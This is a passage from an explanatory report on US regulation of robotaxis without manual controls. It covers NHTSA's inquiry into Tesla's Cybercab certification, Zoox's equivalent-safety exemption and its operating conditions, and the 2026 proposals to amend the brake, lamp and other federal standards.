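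The question on brakes quotes the foot-control rule and asks how the Cybercab meets it. The questions on mirrors and turn signals raise a milder form of the same difficulty. Tesla could say that cameras show the ADS what is behind the car, but riders would still lose the mirrors they check before opening a door. Software can cancel a turn signal without a steering wheel, which would achieve the purpose of the lamp standard but not match its wording.

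NHTSA's questions about temporary controls are new. It asked whether a person can drive the Cybercab with temporary controls attached, whether Tesla relied on such controls when it certified the car, and for which standards. The agency may already have had this in mind a week earlier, when it described the Cybercab as lacking "permanently attached" controls. If a maker plugged in a steering wheel and brake pedal to run the official tests, certified the car on the results, and unplugged the controls before carrying passengers, the car would have had a foot control during testing but not in service. NHTSA has not said that Tesla did this.

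Federal law prohibits manufacturers from disabling safety equipment that the standards require, and NHTSA asked Tesla to explain how removing temporary controls would comply with that ban. The stability control standard does not require a steering wheel, so Tesla could say that a plug-in wheel is only a test tool, like the machine that NHTSA's testers mount on the wheel. That answer does not work for the brakes, because the brake standard requires a foot control. If the plug-in pedal is what meets that requirement, Tesla should not remove it, and if the pedal is only a test tool, the finished car lacks the required control.

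Tesla had until 30 September to reply and asked for eight more weeks. NHTSA gave it until 30 October. Tesla met the new deadline, but Rivers reported on 6 November that its public filing consists of one sentence declaring the entire file confidential. Zoox had also withheld its answers on individual standards, but it published its legal argument. Because Tesla did not publish its argument, outsiders cannot judge whether it is better than Zoox's. NHTSA had announced no finding when Rivers wrote.

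### What depends on the outcome

A maker that takes an exemption may deploy only 2,500 non-compliant vehicles a year, while a maker that self-certifies faces no such limit. Tesla's present fleet of 1,000 Cybercabs would fit under the cap, but its chief executive, Elon Musk, wants to build millions of them, according to Axios' *Tesla's Cybercab triggers regulatory game of chicken*. If Tesla's certification stands, the company can grow as fast as its factories and state law allow, while Zoox, which took the exemption, stays under the limit. Other makers would then have little reason to apply for exemptions.

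If NHTSA decides against Tesla, it can seek civil penalties and a recall. Makers often fix recalled cars with a software update, but Tesla would have to fit a pedal, take the cars out of service or get an exemption, as Zoox did. Tesla could also contest the decision. Three former senior NHTSA officials told Roy that the dispute might go to court, and one pointed out that the agency has not always won such cases. Failing to cooperate with an inquiry carries separate penalties. In 2022 Zoox faced up to $24,423 a day, to a maximum of about $122 million, if it failed to answer NHTSA's Special Order fully and truthfully. Anyone who falsified or withheld information risked up to 15 years in prison.

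Delay favours the maker, because an Audit Query does not take cars off the road. The Zoox inquiry lasted 29 months, and an inquiry into Tesla of the same length would end in early 2029. Long before then, NHTSA may have dropped the brake-pedal rule for vehicles that only an ADS can drive. The Next Web, a technology news site, said in September that it expected this change before the end of 2026, and suggested that Tesla might be accused only of moving ahead of a rule change. New Cybercabs could then comply on that point, but the change would not make earlier certificates correct, and the mirror and signal rules would need separate changes.

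The standards in dispute don't measure how the software handles traffic, so a finding in Tesla's favor would not show that the Cybercab drives well. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor at the University of South Carolina, told Roy that nothing Tesla has made public suggests it is close to running a car without controls safely across the range of conditions the car would meet. NHTSA is looking at Tesla's driving software in separate investigations, including one into crashes in fog and sun glare, one of which killed a pedestrian.

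## Temporary exemptions and the first approval for paid rides

A manufacturer can also acknowledge that its car does not meet a federal standard and ask NHTSA for an exemption to build it. Zoox applied for one on 22 August 2025, less than three weeks after NHTSA closed its inquiry into the company's self-certification. The exemption took effect on 31 July 2026, and Zoox became the first company with federal permission to charge for rides in a car without manual controls.

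### What a maker has to show

Section 30113 of Title 49 of the US Code allows the Secretary of Transportation to exempt vehicles from safety standards for a limited time. The Secretary has delegated this power to NHTSA, which set out its procedure in Part 555 of its regulations, so lawyers speak of a "Part 555 exemption". An application must meet at least one of four grounds:

- Economic hardship: complying would cause substantial hardship to a maker that has tried in good faith to comply.
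- New safety feature: the exemption would make it easier to develop or road-test a feature at least as safe as the standard requires.
- Low emissions: the exemption would make it easier to develop or road-test a low-emission vehicle without unreasonably lowering its safety.
- Equivalent safety: complying would prevent the maker from selling a vehicle that is overall at least as safe as vehicles that meet the standards.

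Zoox applied on the ground of equivalent safety. Because the statute refers to the "overall" level of safety, NHTSA compares whole vehicles, and a car that is less safe in one respect can still qualify if it is safer in another. A manufacturer applying on the ground of a new safety feature has to match the safety level of the particular standard it wants to be exempted from. The low-emission ground allows some loss of safety, provided the loss is not unreasonable.

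Hardship exemptions last up to three years, but only makers that built no more than 10,000 vehicles in the previous year qualify, which rules out companies such as Ford and General Motors. Exemptions on the other grounds last up to two years and cover at most 2,500 vehicles in any 12 months. Zoox is therefore limited to 5,000 vehicles, or six months' output at the rate Amazon eventually hopes to reach. Some members of Congress want to raise the cap. Makers can apply for renewal. NHTSA can also set terms that last for the "useful life" of the exempted vehicles, so the agency evidently expects them to stay on the road after the exemption ends.

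An applicant must meet one of the grounds, and NHTSA must also find that the exemption is in the public interest and consistent with the aims of the vehicle safety law. The statute does not define the public interest, so the applicant has to argue that the exemption serves it, and the agency has wide discretion. In its March 2026 Federal Register notice, NHTSA said that it could set terms to make sure an exemption serves the public interest and to oversee how the vehicles operate. For Zoox, those terms became the main federal control on the driving software.

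### From application to decision

NHTSA first acknowledges an application without judging it. In its September 2025 notice on Zoox, the agency said it could ask the company for more information and would invite public comment only once it had enough to consider the merits. A long exchange of questions can therefore delay a case before the public has a formal chance to comment.

NHTSA asked Zoox about the vehicle's design, its ADS and how the company would run the service. The agency's file on the case (NHTSA, 2026) includes Zoox's answers of 15 January 2026, as well as an owner's manual, an airbag label, a rescue sheet and training material for emergency crews from two weeks later. On 11 March the agency opened a 30-day comment period on the application and the conditions it should attach. Zoox had asked NHTSA to keep parts of its material confidential, so the public commented on redacted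 copies. The process took just over eleven months.

### Why a demonstration exemption was not enough

Zoox was already carrying passengers under a different kind of exemption, under Section 30114. That section lets NHTSA exempt vehicles for particular purposes, including research and demonstrations, without requiring one of the four grounds, holding a comment period or applying the 2,500-vehicle cap. NHTSA can grant these exemptions by letter, and it answered Zoox's June 2025 request in two months.

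This route served imported vehicles for most of its history. Between 2016 and 2024, NHTSA exempted 347 imported self-driving vehicles for 295 projects in 31 states (NHTSA, 2025). The agency opened the route to American-built vehicles in 2025 after concluding that the statute's wording had never excluded them.

However, Zoox could not earn money. The letter banned fares and indirect charges, including subscriptions and delivery fees built into the price of goods. NHTSA imposed the ban as a condition, but section 30114 does not mention fares. In its request, Zoox had argued that the section does not expressly prohibit commercial activity.

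The permission was also a poor basis for a growing business. It covered only specific listed vehicles, and Zoox could run no more than 50 of them at once until it had reported on a full month of operation and met with NHTSA to discuss the results. It expired after one year, when Zoox would have to export the vehicles, destroy them or certify that they would stay off public roads. Zoox received the commercial exemption four days before the demonstration permission was due to expire.

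### The petitions that came before

Nuro, a California developer of delivery robots, was the only earlier applicant in this group to succeed.

| Vehicle | Applied | Request | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuro R2, a delivery vehicle with no room for people | October 2018 | To omit the mirrors and windscreen and depart from part of the reversing-camera rule | Granted February 2020 |
| GM's Cruise AV, based on the Chevrolet Bolt | January 2018 | Relief from parts of 16 standards, for a car with no steering wheel or pedals | No decision; GM withdrew in 2020 |
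| Ford's self-driving hybrid | July 2021 | To run vehicles without usable human controls | No decision; Ford withdrew in early 2023 |
| GM's Cruise Origin, a shuttle with facing seats | February 2022 | To run a purpose-built vehicle without manual controls | No decision; GM shelved the vehicle in 2024 |
| Zoox robotaxi | August 2025 | Relief from parts of eight standards | Granted July 2026 |

Each maker asked for an exemption covering up to 2,500 vehicles a year. Nuro had the easiest case. Its R2 could not exceed 25 miles per hour, so it was legally a low-speed vehicle and had to meet only a short standard, FMVSS 500. The foot-brake rule does not apply to low-speed vehicles. The R2 carried no people who could lose the ability to stop it from inside, and Nuro could argue that a front end without hard glass or protruding mirrors would be less harmful to pedestrians. NHTSA granted the exemption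 on the low-emission ground and required Nuro to report on its operations and inform the communities where the vehicles would run.

GM and Ford planned to carry people, and neither received an answer from NHTSA. NHTSA took 14 months to put GM's first petition out for comment. It put the Origin petition out for comment within five months, in July 2022, but still had not ruled on it two years later. InsideEVs noted in 2026 that Cruise, GM's self-driving subsidiary, never received the exemption.

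Waiting for an exemption was expensive for Zoox partly because its competitor Waymo did not need one. According to Tolomia's *Amazon's Zoox wins federal clearance to deploy paid robotaxis without steering wheels* (2026), Waymo is exempt from this requirement because its cars keep conventional controls. Waymo could therefore charge for rides with only state permission and use the income and experience to expand its fleet. When eWeek published *Zoox Robotaxi Refresh Hinges on NHTSA Decision for Driverless Design*, Zoox had driven nearly 2 million miles without a driver and carried about 350,000 passengers, but all its rides were still free.

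Delay also made it hard to plan a factory. Until July 2026 an exemption could cover only vehicles built after it took effect, so cars built during the wait would have been ineligible for paid service. A maker that held off production had to keep designers and suppliers on hand without knowing when a decision would come, and once exempted it had two years to recover the cost.

Some of the failures had causes other than regulatory delay. Ford withdrew its exemption petition after it and Volkswagen closed their joint self-driving company, Argo AI. Cruise lost its California permits in October 2023, after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian that another vehicle had thrown into its path. But GM cited regulatory uncertainty over the Origin's unusual design when it shelved the vehicle in July 2024 and told Cruise to use a new version of the Chevrolet Bolt instead.

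### How Zoox's vehicle could count as equally safe

NHTSA's *Notice of grant of application for temporary exemption* covers parts of the eight standards in Zoox's application. Three of them (201, 205 and 208) concern protection in a crash, but the exemption does not allow Zoox to protect its riders less well in a collision. According to Motor1's *Zoox Can Start Charging For Steering Wheel-Free Robotaxis In Las Vegas*, the waived provisions in these three standards concern sun visors, the abrasion and distortion limits for the windscreen, and the placement of the airbag warning label. The inward-facing seats evidently caused less legal trouble than the lack of a place for a driver.

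The more important provisions concern what a driver would use, and the comparison works differently for each of them.

Brakes are the easiest to compare, because NHTSA can measure how well a car stops whether a person or a computer applies them. According to Axios' *Zoox's regulatory win is a win for Tesla, too* (2026), the relevant question is whether the vehicle's stopping distance is at least as good as that of a car with a brake pedal. Testers normally measure that distance from the moment a foot presses the pedal. For vehicles without a pedal, NHTSA's June 2026 proposal for the brake standard would measure it from the moment the electronic braking command is sent. The agency considers the two starting points functionally equivalent, according to Crowell & Moring's *NHTSA Proposes Updates to Federal Brake Standards for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026).

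Neither measurement includes the time it takes to notice a hazard, so a good result shows that the brakes work as well as an ordinary car's, but not that the ADS will apply them in time.

The case for treating an ADS as equivalent to mirrors is that its sensors cover at least the same area. A regulator can check where the sensors point much more easily than whether the software recognises a cyclist in the area they cover. Without mirrors, riders also need some other protection when they open a door, which a car could provide with its sensors or by holding the door shut.

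The argument for waiving the wiper and defroster requirements is that nobody drives by looking through Zoox's windscreen, and the same reasoning covers the waived limits on scratches and distortion in the glass. But rain and dirt can cover a camera or a laser sensor, and no federal standard tests the equipment that keeps the sensors clear. Zoox's exemption reduces the problem by keeping the vehicles off the road in bad weather.

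NHTSA Administrator Jonathan Morrison told Reuters that the vehicle's systems "exceed the equivalent performance requirements of a compliant vehicle", but added that the agency still wanted to make sure the ADS would operate appropriately (Carrier Management, 2026). The evidence for his claim is strongest for the brakes. For mirrors and wipers, equivalence depends on how well the ADS perceives the road.

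### What NHTSA did not judge

NHTSA did not decide whether Zoox's software drives well. In the passage of the decision that Axios quoted, the agency noted that no performance requirements exist for an ADS that replaces a human driver, and that in an exemption decision it "has no authority to require a higher level of safety performance."

This position follows from the statute, which requires a comparison with a vehicle that meets the federal standards. A converted robotaxi with a steering wheel can meet all of those standards no matter how badly its software drives. If NHTSA refused Zoox an exemption because of its software, it would be demanding something from Zoox that federal law does not demand from Waymo.

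Zoox's riders have no pedal to press if the software fails, so their safety depends more on the software and on outside help. A comparison of "overall" safety should arguably take this into account. NHTSA found the vehicles equivalent and dealt with the software through conditions on the exemption.

A recall within weeks of the decision showed why the distinction matters. Zoox recalled cars over smoke detection in July 2026 after one of them drove into a fire scene, according to Tolomia. Better brakes or a clearer windscreen would not have solved that problem.

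Axios expected NHTSA's limited role to make it easier for Tesla to self-certify the Cybercab. This is true to the extent that Tesla would not have to prove the quality of its software to federal regulators either. But NHTSA's limited role does not help Tesla comply with the wording of the foot-control rule, from which Zoox needed an exemption.

### Comments for and against

Supporters of the application included the Consumer Technology Association (2026), a trade group, and the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours limited government. MEMA (2026), which represents parts suppliers, linked the case to its wider campaign for rules that do not favour a particular technology. It cited the exemption ground for new safety features, but Zoox had applied on the basis of equivalent safety, and NHTSA decided the case on that basis.

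The Transportation Trades Department, the transport arm of the AFL-CIO union federation, opposed the application. The National Safety Council, a safety charity, had argued in comments on an earlier NHTSA proposal that unproven technology should not operate on public roads, where conditions are unpredictable, and that federal oversight should be mandatory.

NHTSA believes that it cannot make a driving test a condition of equivalence, and this is its reply to anyone who wanted it to test the software before approving the vehicle. The reply is about the law and does not address the safety objection. An opponent can accept NHTSA's reading of the statute and still think that Congress should change it, or that NHTSA should have refused the application because the exemption was not in the public interest. The statute gives the agency more freedom in judging the public interest than in judging equivalence.

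### The conditions on Zoox

NHTSA controls Zoox mostly through the terms of the exemption. These center on an Operational Authorization, a document that sets out where and how Zoox may run its vehicles. Zoox can start under an initial authorization and ask for wider limits later, and NHTSA can update the document as the ADS improves without changing the equipment exemption.

The arrangement suits a technology that changes with each software release. Under the 2025 demonstration letter, Zoox had to ask permission for almost any change in operation and allow NHTSA 45 days to respond. The drawback of the new approach is that the public commented on the application before it could know how widely NHTSA would eventually let the vehicles operate. In the March 2026 notice, NHTSA promised to publish any letters changing the operational terms, but it did not promise another round of comments.

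Baker Donelson's *NHTSA Signals Flexible Approach to AV Regulation* describes the main conditions. Trained remote assistants must be available at all times, and the vehicles may not operate in adverse weather. Children under eight may not ride unaccompanied, whereas the demonstration letter had barred them altogether. Zoox must tell NHTSA about major software and hardware releases and send monthly reports on events such as lane departures, traffic citations and ADS disengagements.

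Zoox also has to report incidents within set periods and provide crash data, video and police reports. Such supervision can be detailed. The demonstration letter required Zoox to report every loss of contact with its operations centre longer than 15 seconds, and any braking or acceleration harder than 0.5 g, which is half the acceleration due to gravity. It also required video of each event in the monthly reports, which Zoox had to keep for at least four months. These reports can reveal a pattern of near misses before a serious crash occurs. NHTSA relies on Zoox to collect and submit the data, but can compare the reports with video, police records and complaints.

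Under two other conditions, all remote operators must be in the United States and Zoox must publish maps of the areas where its vehicles run, according to Carrier Management. Zoox may not sell the vehicles to the public, so it remains responsible for the whole fleet.

NHTSA can change, suspend or revoke the authorization at its discretion. If it identifies an imminent safety risk, it can order every vehicle to stop operating, a power that Baker Donelson calls a "kill switch". Such an order is much faster than the usual route, in which NHTSA investigates a defect and seeks a recall while the cars stay in use. It can prevent a repeat of a crash, but a rider whose car is failing still depends on the ADS or a remote assistant.

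Zoox could start charging in Las Vegas from 10 August 2026, with a base fare plus charges for distance and time.

### Changes to the process in 2026

NHTSA had already acknowledged that Part 555, which it designed for conventional vehicles, was too slow for self-driving ones. In a letter to manufacturers in June 2025, it promised faster decisions and more flexible terms. It announced several of the resulting changes on 30 July 2026, together with Zoox's approval.

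The most practical change was an interim final rule, which an agency issues without first completing the usual round of public comment. The rule lets the Administrator apply an exemption to vehicles built before the exemption took effect. Under the old rule, Zoox could not have used its existing fleet of 105 vehicles in the paid service.

The rule may also help Tesla. If NHTSA rejects Tesla's certification of the Cybercab, the cars already on the road will no longer be barred from an exemption because of when they were built. Tesla would still have to show equivalent safety, accept conditions and stay within the cap. But the change makes it less risky for a company to certify a design that may not comply and apply for an exemption only if the agency objects.

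NHTSA also issued interim guidance on how to apply and asked the public for feedback. The guidance makes Operational Authorizations available to later applicants. Robomart may be next, and NHTSA was reviewing its application in July 2026. Its RM5, a delivery vehicle with ten lockers and no cockpit, carries up to 500 pounds at no more than 25 miles per hour, according to Carscoops' *Amazon's Zoox Can Now Charge For Rides* (2026). Like the R2, it is a low-speed vehicle under FMVSS 500 with no driver on board, so Nuro's exemption is a closer precedent for it than Zoox's. NHTSA said it would seek comments on the merits of the application after an initial evaluation.

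A month earlier, on 26 June, the agency had dropped a more ambitious plan, the ADS-Equipped Vehicle Safety, Transparency, and Evaluation Program (AV STEP), which it had proposed in January 2025. Companies that volunteered would have reported on their operations and accepted some public disclosure, and could have received exemptions in return. Independent assessors would have reviewed their safety work, giving NHTSA an outside opinion on matters that the FMVSS do not cover.

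NHTSA concluded that too few companies would join the voluntary programme. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, the main trade group for car makers, warned that the reporting burden would outweigh the benefits for most potential applicants. The ACES Mobility Coalition, another industry group, objected to new operating restrictions. Commenters also disagreed about the independent assessors and about whether the programme would duplicate state oversight. The programme offered little to a company such as Waymo, which could already operate without an exemption.

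The withdrawal left a gap in federal oversight. NHTSA can impose detailed conditions on Zoox because Zoox needs permission to leave out a brake pedal and mirrors. It can't do the same with Waymo, whose much larger fleet is also driven by software but keeps the required equipment. Waymo still has to report crashes under a separate NHTSA order, and the agency can investigate defects in its software. But NHTSA supervises companies that remove the controls most closely, whether or not their software is the riskiest.

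NHTSA's power to set conditions for Zoox and similar companies may also be temporary. The agency said in *Trump's Transportation Department Cuts Red Tape to Safely Fast-Track Automated Vehicle Innovation* that individual exemptions might no longer be necessary once it finished updating the standards. A maker that didn't need an exemption wouldn't have to accept its conditions, unless NHTSA had by then written equivalent requirements for the driving software.

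## Rewriting the standards for vehicles without a driver

An amendment changes a standard for every maker, with no end date, whereas an exemption lets one maker depart from it for a couple of years. Once the brake standard no longer requires a pedal in a car that nobody can drive, a maker can certify that car like any other, without an application, a cap of 2,500 vehicles a year or special conditions. NHTSA made its first such changes in 2022. By early December 2026 it had since proposed changes to six standards and announced plans to change five others, but had finalised none of them.

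### How NHTSA amends a standard

NHTSA publishes a notice of proposed rulemaking in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal, with the new wording and its reasons, and anyone can then comment. The agency allowed 30 days for comments on the simpler proposals of 2026 and extended the period for the brake proposal to two months after the law firm Varnum asked for more time. After the comment period, NHTSA has to consider the comments, respond to the significant ones and publish a final rule.

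An amended standard normally takes effect between 180 days and one year after the final rule, but NHTSA can choose another date for good cause. It wants the change to the gear display rule to take effect immediately, because manufacturers need no time to prepare when a requirement is removed.

A company or group that the rule harms has 59 days to ask a federal court of appeals to review it. Courts can overturn the removal of a safety requirement as well as the creation of one. The insurer State Farm sued when NHTSA dropped a rule that required airbags or automatic seat belts, and in 1983 the Supreme Court held that the agency had not adequately explained its decision. NHTSA must therefore adequately explain, for each requirement it now removes, why the safety need no longer exists or what else will meet it.

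The 2022 rule took two years from proposal to final text. The Department of Transportation's trucking regulator has recently moved faster, taking just under 13 months to turn three deregulatory proposals from May 2025 into final rules, according to Covington's *Federal Vehicle Safety at Midyear* (2026). At that pace, NHTSA would finish its March 2026 proposals in spring 2027 and the brake rule that summer. The brake rule would take until mid-2028 if it moved at the pace of the 2022 rule.

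### The 2022 rule on protecting occupants

The rule of 30 March 2022 amended 13 standards that protect people during a crash. Many of those standards used the driver's seat or the steering wheel as a reference point, so manufacturers were unsure which requirements applied to which seat in a car that had neither.

NHTSA's solution was to define the driver's position by its controls. "Manually operated driving controls" are a system that an occupant uses for real-time, sustained control of steering or speed, and they must be placed where an occupant can use them, whether or not anyone is doing so. A front seat without such controls is a passenger seat, even on the left, and must give its occupant the protection required for a passenger seat.

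The difference between the rules for driver and front passenger airbags matters most for children, who are more likely to sit in the left front seat once it has no steering wheel. Front passenger airbags have to pass tests meant to limit harm to small children, while driver airbags do not. NHTSA (2026) told Congress that it was still studying the risk an airbag poses to a child in that seat.

The rule also dropped the steering-column impact requirements for cars without a steering wheel and excluded vehicles designed to carry no people, such as delivery robots, from the occupant-protection standards. It otherwise kept the existing occupant protections.

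Sidley describes the definition of manual controls as central to the current amendments, since each proposal uses it to determine which cars qualify for relief. Under this definition, an emergency stop button is not a manual control because pressing a button once is not sustained control, so a manufacturer can include one and still benefit from the exceptions. A steering wheel is a manual control even if nobody ever touches it. Waymo's converted Jaguars must meet every existing requirement, as must any future car that an owner can drive by hand on some trips.

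The 2022 rule did not change the standards meant to prevent crashes, including those on brakes, mirrors and lamps. Sidley's *NHTSA Proposes Amending Federal Crash Avoidance Standards for Autonomous Vehicles* identifies this as the main difference between the 2022 rule and the 2026 proposals. The 2022 rule was also based on conventional forward-facing seats, and NHTSA's researchers are still adapting crash-test dummies for people who recline or ride backwards. The rule left some crash-protection requirements unresolved, such as those for sun visors and airbag warning labels, and Zoox needed relief from both four years later.

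### The proposals of 2026

NHTSA first examined how 81 standards apply to unusual vehicle designs and published the results in four volumes, according to its *Notice and Request for Comment*. It began the amendments with the simplest items: the gear display, the wipers and defroster and, as National Law Review's *NHTSA's Commitment to a Federal AV Standard* (2026) reported, the tyre placard. This label gives tyre pressures and load limits, and the rule defines its position relative to the driver's door.

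| Standard | Change for cars without manual controls | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 102, transmission | Ends the gear display requirement | Proposed 16 March; comments closed 15 April |
| 103 and 104, defrosting and wiping | Creates an exception from the windscreen requirements | Proposed in March; comments closed 15 April |
| 110, tyre placard | Adapts the placard rule | Proposed 1 April; comments closed 1 May |
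| 135, brakes | Ends the requirement for hand and foot controls | Proposed 26 June; comments closed 26 August |
| 108, lamps | Adapts the lighting rules and allows optional cyan lamps | Announced 23 October; comments closed 25 November |
| 101, controls and displays | Not yet published | Announced July |
| 111, mirrors and rear view | Not yet published | Announced July |
| 126, stability control | Not yet published | Announced July |
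| 201 and 208, sun visors and warning labels | Not yet published | Announced July |

The wiper and defroster change has a potentially important limit. NHTSA's March report to Congress described the change as covering vehicles that have neither manual controls nor outward-facing cameras or sensors behind the windscreen. An ADS whose cameras look through the glass needs a clear windscreen as much as a human driver would.

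Besides removing obstacles, the lighting proposal would let makers fit "ADS marker lamps", steady cyan lights that come on only when nobody is expected to watch the road, according to Potter, in *Feds Wants Robotaxis To Use Cyan Lights To Signal Self-Driving Mode*. The lamps would be optional, so other road users could not take their absence as proof that a person is driving. Carter (2026), in *NHTSA Proposes Cyan Lights For AVs, And Other Conveniently Tesla-Specific Changes*, suspected that the package particularly suits Tesla. Zoox would benefit too, because its exemption also covers parts of the lamp standard.

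NHTSA has not quantified the savings. In the gear-display notice, the agency said it could not estimate how many vehicles the change would affect, and that without the change manufacturers would seek exemptions rather than install a useless display.

NHTSA has suggested that individual exemptions may become unnecessary, but that depends on amending every provision that these cars don't meet, since failing one is enough to make a car non-compliant. Zoox has relief from parts of eight standards. NHTSA has proposed changes to four of them (103, 104, 108 and 135) and announced changes to three (111, 201 and 208). The eighth, Standard 205 on window glass, is missing from the list that NHTSA published in July. Unless the agency adds it, Zoox will have to keep an exemption for its windscreen or fit different glass.

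### What the brake proposal would change

The June proposal on FMVSS 135 goes further than the others because brakes, unlike displays, do physical work. It would still require a foot-operated service brake and a hand- or foot-operated parking brake, but only in vehicles with manual controls. NHTSA's Administrator, Jonathan Morrison, told Bloomberg that the aim was to keep "those same performance requirements but get rid of the design-restricting elements", according to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026). Zoox made much the same case about performance and design in 2022, when it defended its certificate.

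In a car without manual controls, on-board systems would have to apply the brakes. NHTSA would not accept a design in which the braking signal can come only from outside the car. Such a car could not brake if the radio link failed. The wording does not appear to rule out a remote stop command in addition to the on-board system.

The current standard describes a brake control that somebody presses, so NHTSA needed a new definition for cars without a pedal. In these cars, the "service brake control" would be the component that turns an electronic command into mechanical braking input, such as a linear actuator (a motor that pushes a rod in a straight line).

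The tests have to change as well. At present a tester presses the pedal with a measured force, which the standard limits to 500 newtons so that weaker drivers can still stop the car. For a car without a pedal, the maker would specify the input instead. Automotive Testing Technology International points out that engineers have not agreed which digital signal corresponds to a human panic stop. One maker's software may command a rate of deceleration, while another's commands a torque or an actuator position. An independent laboratory would need the maker's confidential signal definitions to run the test.

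A maker could specify a harder braking command than the ADS ever gives in traffic, and the test would then measure braking that riders would never experience. NHTSA could reduce this risk by asking makers to show that the ADS uses the test command in an emergency. A maker has no reason to specify a weak command, because a longer stop would make its car fail.

Heat also complicates brake tests, because brakes lose friction as they get hot and a computer that aims for a particular deceleration will automatically apply them harder to compensate. The proposal does not settle whether testers should leave this function on, which shows how the whole car behaves, or turn it off, which shows how much the hardware has faded.

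The proposal would also require the brake warning light to be visible from every seat, instead of just placing it in the driver's view as the current standard does, so that passengers can decide whether to use the car. NHTSA asked whether a phone notification might inform them better. The light would no longer have to come on when the parking brake is applied, because the ADS already monitors that brake.

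Some changes would apply to conventional cars too. A parking brake would no longer have to work by friction, so manufacturers could use a mechanical lock in the drivetrain. The brake would still have to hold the car for five minutes on a 20% slope and stay engaged mechanically, so that a loss of power could not release it.

### What the stopping test measures

NHTSA does not propose to relax the stopping distances. For the main test, with cold brakes, the limit depends on speed:

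S = 0.10V + 0.0060V²

S is the longest permitted distance in metres and V is the starting speed in kilometres per hour. From 100 km/h, the first term is 10 metres and the second is 60, so the limit is 70 metres. From 50 km/h, the limit is 5 plus 15, or 20 metres, which is less than a third of the distance permitted from 100 km/h.

The first term is roughly an allowance for the brakes to take effect, equal to the distance the car covers in 0.36 seconds. The second is the distance the car then needs to stop if it slows at a steady 6.4 metres per second squared, about two-thirds of the acceleration due to gravity. The car is allowed a longer distance after repeated braking has heated the brakes, when at least one of two stops from 100 km/h must take no more than 89 metres.

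The federal test leaves out the time the software takes to react, which can decide whether the car crashes. Suppose an ADS at 100 km/h has 70 metres to stop for a stalled lorry, and the car's brakes only just meet the standard. If the ADS commands full braking immediately, the car stops just short of the lorry. If it recognises the lorry one second late, the car travels 28 metres before the brakes receive a command, and hits the lorry at about 68 km/h. The car would pass the test in either case, because the tester starts measuring when the command goes out.

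In the proposal, NHTSA acknowledged that it was not addressing whether an ADS applies the brakes appropriately "given a specific driving scenario". It also took no position on how a passenger should be able to tell the car to stop, or on how the ADS should respond. It intends to handle such problems through its authority over defects for now, and through separate standards for driving software later.

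### Planned standards for the driving software

The plan for such standards goes back to NHTSA's *Framework for Automated Driving System Safety* (2020), a notice in which the agency asked the public how to define and assess the safety of an ADS. It focused on the software's main functions, including interpreting sensor data, planning a route and following it. NHTSA thought it was too early to issue standards for these functions, according to the car-industry magazine SEMA News. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation agreed in 2021 that it was too early to decide how far ADSs needed their own standards.

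NHTSA now wants to identify "behavioral competencies", the driving tasks that an ADS must be able to perform, and to set a test for each. Handling school buses and construction zones would be natural candidates, because Waymo's cars have had trouble with both. Morrison wants standards precise enough for a maker to know "with certainty" whether its vehicle meets them.

That precision is hard to achieve for driving, because what counts as a cautious response to a cyclist depends on the road, the light, the traffic and what the cyclist does next. Manufacturers could game fixed test scenarios, as NHTSA worried in 2018, while varied scenarios could give different results for the same car.

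The agency is researching ways around the problem. One is augmented reality, in which testers add virtual objects to a real drive on a closed course, so that they can test a car in dangerous situations without endangering anyone. Researchers are also studying simulation and independent trip recorders that could be used to check a maker's account of how its cars drive.

On 30 July 2026, NHTSA announced a partnership with SAE Industry Technologies Consortia, an affiliate of the body that publishes the automation levels. The partnership will fund A2SCEND, a three-year, $5 million consortium in which experts will gather data for the first performance standards. NHTSA hopes the project will lead to a single national standard in place of varying state rules.

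NHTSA wants final standards before President Trump's term ends in January 2029, but a three-year project that began in mid-2026 would run until mid-2029. The agency would have to write its rules from partial results or miss its target. In its July regulatory agenda, the department gave October 2026 as the date for an advance notice on how to assess ADS performance, but an advance notice is only the first step towards a rule.

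Car makers have doubts about using human drivers as a safety benchmark. In comments on a draft international regulation, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026) objected that nobody had defined the human baseline or explained how to demonstrate equivalence with it. It recommended objective measures based on specific scenarios. These would be easier to enforce, but a car could pass every scenario and still crash more often than human drivers in situations the tests left out.

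### Whether competence should come first

NHTSA is removing the requirements for manual controls before it has any standard for the software that replaces the driver. Many critics want the software standard first. The Congressional Research Service reports that safety groups generally want more testing and stricter evaluation before deployment. Jalopnik's *NHTSA's Plan For Autonomous Car Brakes* objected that the agency was relying on the software to stop the car when something goes wrong, while the passenger may be unable to do anything.

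The most specific request for delay came from the American Association of Motor Vehicle Administrators (AAMVA), which represents the state and provincial officials who license drivers, register vehicles and enforce vehicle safety laws in the United States and Canada. In its comment of 26 August, AAMVA (2026) asked NHTSA to defer the brake amendment until the agency had decided how on-board braking and a passenger's stop control would work together. It argued that without common rules these features would be ambiguous and inconsistent. A rider might find a button in one robotaxi and a touchscreen menu in the next. AAMVA also wanted to keep manual brake controls for passengers and emergency crews.

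NHTSA replies in *Trump's Transportation Department Launches Commonsense Updates to Brake Pedal Requirements for AVs* that it is developing performance requirements separately and that its power over defects already covers unsafe ADS behaviour. The agency can investigate a dangerous car and oversee a recall even if the car meets every standard. This power has had some effect. Waymo recalled thousands of vehicles and suspended motorway service in 2026 after its cars drove through construction zones at speed. But the recall came after the fault had appeared on public roads, and a competence test might have caught it earlier.

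Supporters of NHTSA's order can add that the federal standards have never tested human driving either. A brake test shows that a car will stop when somebody presses the pedal, but it doesn't test whether the driver will press it in time. That is true, but human drivers have to pass a state driving test, and a court can take away the licence of one who drives dangerously. No comparable national test exists for an ADS.

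Keeping the brake pedal would not provide that test. Waymo's converted cars have brake pedals, but their software still drove them into construction zones and repeatedly failed to slow or stop for school buses. A pedal in front of an empty seat does little to help a rider in the back, and a delay would not by itself improve any ADS's driving.

The better argument for delay is that amending the equipment standards would weaken oversight, because NHTSA's conditions on a maker last only as long as the maker needs an exemption. NHTSA could finish the amendments in 2027 or 2028, but the software standards will arrive in early 2029 at the earliest. Between those dates, the agency would supervise purpose-built robotaxis no more closely than it now supervises Waymo's cars.

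Supporters can fairly call that equal treatment. Critics can answer that the supervision of Waymo was too light and that NHTSA should not extend it to more cars. Pedal-free cars could still reach the road under the deferral that AAMVA wants, because their makers could apply for exemptions, within the cap and under NHTSA's conditions, until the agency had settled how a passenger can stop the car.

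## Congress, the states and the limit on numbers

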